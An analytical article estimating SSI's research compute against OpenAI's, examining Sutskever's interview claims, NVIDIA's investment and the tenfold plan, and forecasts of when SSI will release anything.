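Sutskever answered that SSI's research compute was "really not that small". SSI had raised $3 billion. Other labs had raised much more, but he said much of their money was for inference. They also needed engineers and salespeople for their products, and some of their researchers worked on product features. He argued that a lab doing something different doesn't need the largest possible scale to prove its idea, and that SSI had enough compute "to convince ourselves and anyone else" that its approach was correct.

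Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever didn't dispute the figure, but said that how a lab used its compute mattered, and that other labs divided theirs among many projects and modalities, such as text and video. He didn't explain how SSI would recognise a brittle idea.

### Taking inference out of the comparison

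Sutskever's claim about inference is the easiest to test. SSI has not disclosed its spending, so we assume it spent $1 billion a year on compute, all of it for research.

By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI spent about seven times SSI's assumed budget on compute in 2024, or five times excluding inference. This comparison understates the gap, because SSI was founded in June 2024 and had no announced funding until September.

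Rougher figures from Epoch AI imply a 2025 bill of close to $17 billion, split about evenly between R&D and inference, so excluding inference cuts the ratio from about 17:1 to about 8:1.

OpenAI's accounts suggest a somewhat larger gap. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025 and $6.05 billion for the cost of revenue. These payments also total about $17 billion, but the R&D payment would put the research ratio at nearly 11:1. Some of the money may have paid for things other than compute. TechSpot puts OpenAI's entire R&D expense, including staff, at $19.18 billion, so the ratio could be at most about 19:1.

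Sutskever was right that leaving out inference makes the gap much smaller. In 2025, doing so cut the gap in half. But OpenAI was growing so fast that its research compute in 2025 exceeded its entire compute budget for 2024. Patel's figure of $5 billion to $6 billion was close to Epoch AI's estimate of all R&D compute for 2024, but was probably too low by the time of the interview.

Annual spending also understates how many chips a fast-growing lab has by the end of the year. At $2 per H100e-hour, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 31 times as large as the fleet $1 billion a year would rent, or about 15 times after halving OpenAI's fleet to exclude inference. The gap was narrower if SSI paid less than $2, which is possible because Google's parent, Alphabet, is an investor in SSI and may have given it a discount.

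The saving on inference may not last either. Sutskever told Patel that he expected even a direct attempt at superintelligence to involve gradual release. He described a system that would start out like a bright 15-year-old and learn jobs by doing them. Running many copies of such a system would require a lot of inference compute, so SSI would take on the cost that he had subtracted from its rivals' budgets.

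### Changing the $1 billion assumption

SSI had $3 billion to spend over the 1.9 years or so between its first round in September 2024 and the NVIDIA deal, so it can't have averaged more than about $1.6 billion a year unless it had unreported funding. The lower limit is much less certain, because a lab can keep most of its money in the bank. The table starts at $250 million and gives OpenAI's spending as a multiple of SSI's.

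| SSI's yearly compute spending | 2024, all compute | 2024, R&D only | 2025, all compute | 2025, R&D only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 27 | 20 | 67 | 33 |
| $500 million | 14 | 10 | 33 | 17 |
| $1 billion | 7 | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| $1.6 billion | 4 | 3 | 10 | 5 |

With the $10.59 billion figure for R&D, the last column would run from 42 down to 7. OpenAI probably spent 5 to 40 times as much on research compute as SSI in 2025. The uncertainty about SSI's spending affects this ratio far more than the choice between estimates for OpenAI.

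### Product work and scattered research

Sutskever's point about engineers and salespeople applies to comparisons of money raised, but it doesn't reduce the R&D compute ratios, which already exclude salaries.

His point about scattered research is stronger. At a ratio of 8:1, SSI could match OpenAI's compute on any question where OpenAI used 12% or less of its R&D compute. That is a large share for one unusual idea, about twice the share that Anthropic gave to all its safety work in one week of July 2026. If SSI spent only $250 million a year, the limit would be 3%, and the argument would be much weaker.

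A small lab can also spread its research across many ideas. If SSI divided $1 billion equally among Patel's 50 ideas, each would get $20 million. And a large lab can quickly concentrate its compute on a promising idea, as OpenAI's reallocation within a week in August 2026 suggests. SSI therefore gains an advantage from its rivals' scattered research only while they don't know what SSI has found or don't believe it matters.

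### Whether a different idea needs less scale

Sutskever said in the interview that making training 100 times larger would make a difference but not transform everything. He thinks the most basic flaw in current models is that they generalise much worse than people. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt. He said he had views on the principle that would fix this but could not discuss them.

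An idea of this kind may need little compute for its first test. If a method lets a model learn from far fewer examples, researchers can train two models on the same small dataset, one with the method and one without, and compare them. A large effect would be obvious even in small models. But the test can't show whether the advantage survives in a model as broad as a frontier system.

If SSI has $1 billion a year, about six months of spending would cover the $518 million programme of testing 50 ideas. On $250 million a year, it could afford the first two steps in one year, but not the tests at a tenth of frontier scale. The claim that SSI could convince itself is therefore credible across most of the plausible range of budgets, but to convince "anyone else" it would also have to show them evidence.

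### NVIDIA's investment and the tenfold plan

In July 2026, eight months after the interview, SSI wrote in a post that Nvidia's investment would "let us 10x our compute in the next 12 months" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI added, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Levy wrote that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer".

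The expansion will use Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation of systems. NVIDIA also said the two companies would work together on its current and future computing platforms. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) says SSI will probably return the investment to NVIDIA by buying its chips.

Without a starting figure, nobody outside SSI can convert "10x" into a number of chips. FutureSearch instead estimates what SSI could afford. It takes an hourly cost of $3.61 and a power requirement of 3.3 kilowatts for each Rubin GPU from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and supposes that SSI spends $2.4 billion a year:

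Number of GPUs = $2.4 billion ÷ ($3.61 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 75,000

Power = 75,000 × 3.3 kilowatts ≈ 0.25 gigawatts

The $3.61 is what a large cloud company pays to own and run a GPU. If SSI rents from a cloud company that charges a 30% markup, the same money pays for about 58,000 GPUs.

FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI's capacity at the end of 2028 is also 0.25 gigawatts, with an 80% range of 0.06 to 1.0. The forecast counts only capacity that SSI controls or has reserved for its exclusive use, so SSI could have more compute than forecast if it shares a cloud company's chips.

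The $2.4 billion figure also provides a rough check on the $1 billion assumption. If Rubin systems deliver two to five times as much compute per dollar as SSI's earlier chips, ten times the compute would cost two to five times as much. A new bill of $2.4 billion a year would then imply an old one of about $500 million to $1.2 billion. This is weak evidence, because FutureSearch chose $2.4 billion as an illustration and SSI has never confirmed it. Still, a starting budget near the $1.6 billion ceiling looks unlikely, since it would put the new bill at $3.2 billion to $8 billion a year.

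### A tenfold rise against a moving target

OpenAI's compute is also growing. The Decoder reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. If SSI was still spending $1 billion a year in mid-2026, the gap in research compute had widened to about 32 to 1.

If OpenAI doubled its spending and chips became 30% more cost-effective, it would have about 2.6 times as much compute in 2027. SSI's tenfold increase would then narrow the gap to about 8:1, roughly where it stood in 2025. If OpenAI's research compute instead grew fourfold, as its total compute did in both 2024 and 2025, the gap would be about 13:1. So even if SSI completes the expansion on time, it will mostly make up for how far it fell behind in 2026.

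The gap is wider when measured in electrical power. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI, which uses 12 gigawatts as an example. That is 48 times FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI in 2028, or 24 times if half of OpenAI's capacity serves customers.

SSI also has to move its work from TPUs to NVIDIA's GPUs, which run different software. FutureSearch lists this among the reasons to expect delay. By November 17, 2026, NVIDIA reported that Rubin racks were running at several cloud companies, but it didn't name SSI as a user.

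### Did the small budget suffice?

The NVIDIA deal fits Sutskever's account well. SSI spent about two years and at most $3 billion looking for a new approach, decided it had found one, and then sought the money to scale it. NVIDIA invested after seeing some of the research. On this reading, the small budget was enough to find the approach, as he had said it would be, and SSI needed more only to scale it.

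A sceptic can answer that a lab with enough compute wouldn't need ten times more. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that SSI's compute was comparable with its rivals' research compute, but by July 2026 SSI was celebrating a tenfold increase. If SSI had kept spending $1 billion a year, it would have been far too small to compete with labs spending tens of billions.

These readings are compatible because they concern different aims. In the interview, Sutskever claimed that SSI had enough compute to prove an idea but conceded that building the best system takes more. The deal is strong evidence that SSI considers its earlier budget too small for its next step, but much weaker evidence that the earlier budget produced a real advance, since only SSI and an investor that sells it chips are known to have judged the research. FutureSearch treats NVIDIA's endorsement as a commercial partner's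 opinion of a research direction and wants an independent assessment of a model.

SSI also may not know yet whether its idea works. Research can be "worth scaling" because small tests look promising and only a larger run can show whether the gain lasts. In that case, SSI will use the new chips to run the test that Patel asked about.

### What has happened since August 2026

In July, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI would release a model in August. Globes repeated the claim on August 26 and reported that unnamed experts believed the model could update its own weights as it read a document. This would be a substantial change, because current models mostly keep new information in temporary memory. Nobody has confirmed that the model can do this, and no model appeared. FutureSearch (2026) reports that more rumours followed in October, and again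 no model appeared.

SSI had released nothing by November 26, 2026. In mid-November, FutureSearch (2026) found nothing newer than the NVIDIA announcement on the company's updates page. FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% in August to 5% in mid-November, and then to 3%.

FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will show the public nothing before the end of 2028. It gives a 30% chance that the first release will be a publication or demonstration, and a 24% chance that it will be a model outsiders can use through a website or API. The forecast relies partly on an interview in which Sutskever was more open to gradual release than before. On one page, FutureSearch dates that interview to July 2026, eight months too late, so it treats his remarks as more recent evidence than they are.

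Forecasts of when SSI will have a frontier-class model vary widely, even from the same forecaster. FutureSearch's reasoning in August 2026 pointed to early 2029. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026), its comparison of six recently founded labs, gives a median of April 2031 and a range from November 2027 to July 2039. A later page gives June 2030. The medians differ by more than two years, although SSI published nothing in between that could explain the changes.

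### Enough to prove an idea?

SSI's budget before the deal was probably enough to find out whether most ideas work. Sutskever claimed as much, and the arithmetic supports him unless SSI spent much less than $500 million a year. The main exception would be ideas whose benefits appear only near frontier scale. The new compute should be enough to test many of those too, because tenfold growth would let SSI run several comparisons at 10% of Grok 4's scale and still have compute left for smaller work.

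A lab can have enough compute to test its ideas and find that they all fail, so even if SSI has enough, that doesn't mean it has proved anything.

### Enough to follow at a lag?

SSI has enough money to build a conventional model that trails the frontier. DeepSeek built one after spending an estimated $500 million or more on hardware. At $2.4 billion a year, SSI's $8 billion would last more than three years if none of it had been spent yet, and perhaps two and a half years given earlier spending.

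Money alone doesn't guarantee a short lag. Thinking Machines Lab has ordered more computing capacity than SSI is likely to have in 2028, yet its first model, Inkling, scored roughly 20 points below the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index. Reflection AI, another new lab, has about 230 staff and rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. Its first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 in October 2026, when the fifth-best model scored 54.

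SSI's team is less than a quarter the size of Reflection AI's, and the company says it is pursuing a new direction, which limits what it can copy from other labs. If it adopted ordinary methods, it could probably follow the frontier labs a year or more behind. It has shown no interest in doing so, and it has released no model from which to measure a lag.

### Enough to lead?

SSI's budget is too small for it to lead using methods its rivals also have. Even if the budget grew tenfold, SSI would need a method roughly eight to 13 times as efficient as OpenAI's to make up for the difference in research compute, and it would have to keep that method to itself. An efficiency gain of that size is possible, since the Transformer brought a larger one at high levels of compute, but every lab could use the Transformer.

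FutureSearch argues that people who invest in SSI and similar labs must expect language models to plateau. Its reasoning is that if AI soon automates AI research, the labs with the best models and the most chips should pull further ahead before a newcomer can catch up. This is a good reason to doubt that SSI will lead, but investors could believe the leaders will probably win and still consider SSI a reasonable bet, without expecting a plateau. SSI was worth $32 billion at its last disclosed price, while its largest rivals are valued at around $1 trillion. An investor at that price would break even on average if SSI had a 3.2% chance of becoming as valuable as they are, ignoring dilution from later share sales and the wait for a return.

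The case for SSI as a leader therefore depends almost entirely on its research, because it has enough money to give a very good idea a chance but not enough to make up for an ordinary one.

### What an outsider cannot know

Better information about SSI's finances would narrow the estimates but not settle the main question. Its annual spending, its remaining cash and the terms of the NVIDIA deal would show whether it started from $250 million or $1 billion a year, and how long it can pay for the larger fleet. A named data centre or cloud contract would be especially useful because it would replace a forecast based on funding with an actual number of chips.

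Only SSI and the few people it has shared results with know what its experiments found. NVIDIA has not said whether it saw results from one model size or several, or whether its own engineers reproduced any of them. It would be most useful to know whether SSI's advantage over a well-tuned conventional method grows with compute, because that would show whether ten times more compute is likely to be worth buying.

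SSI's silence is weak evidence either way. It has promised since its founding to avoid interim products, and a lab with a valuable secret would have as much reason to publish nothing as a lab with no results. A large new funding round would be somewhat better evidence, especially if the investors had seen the research and did not sell chips.
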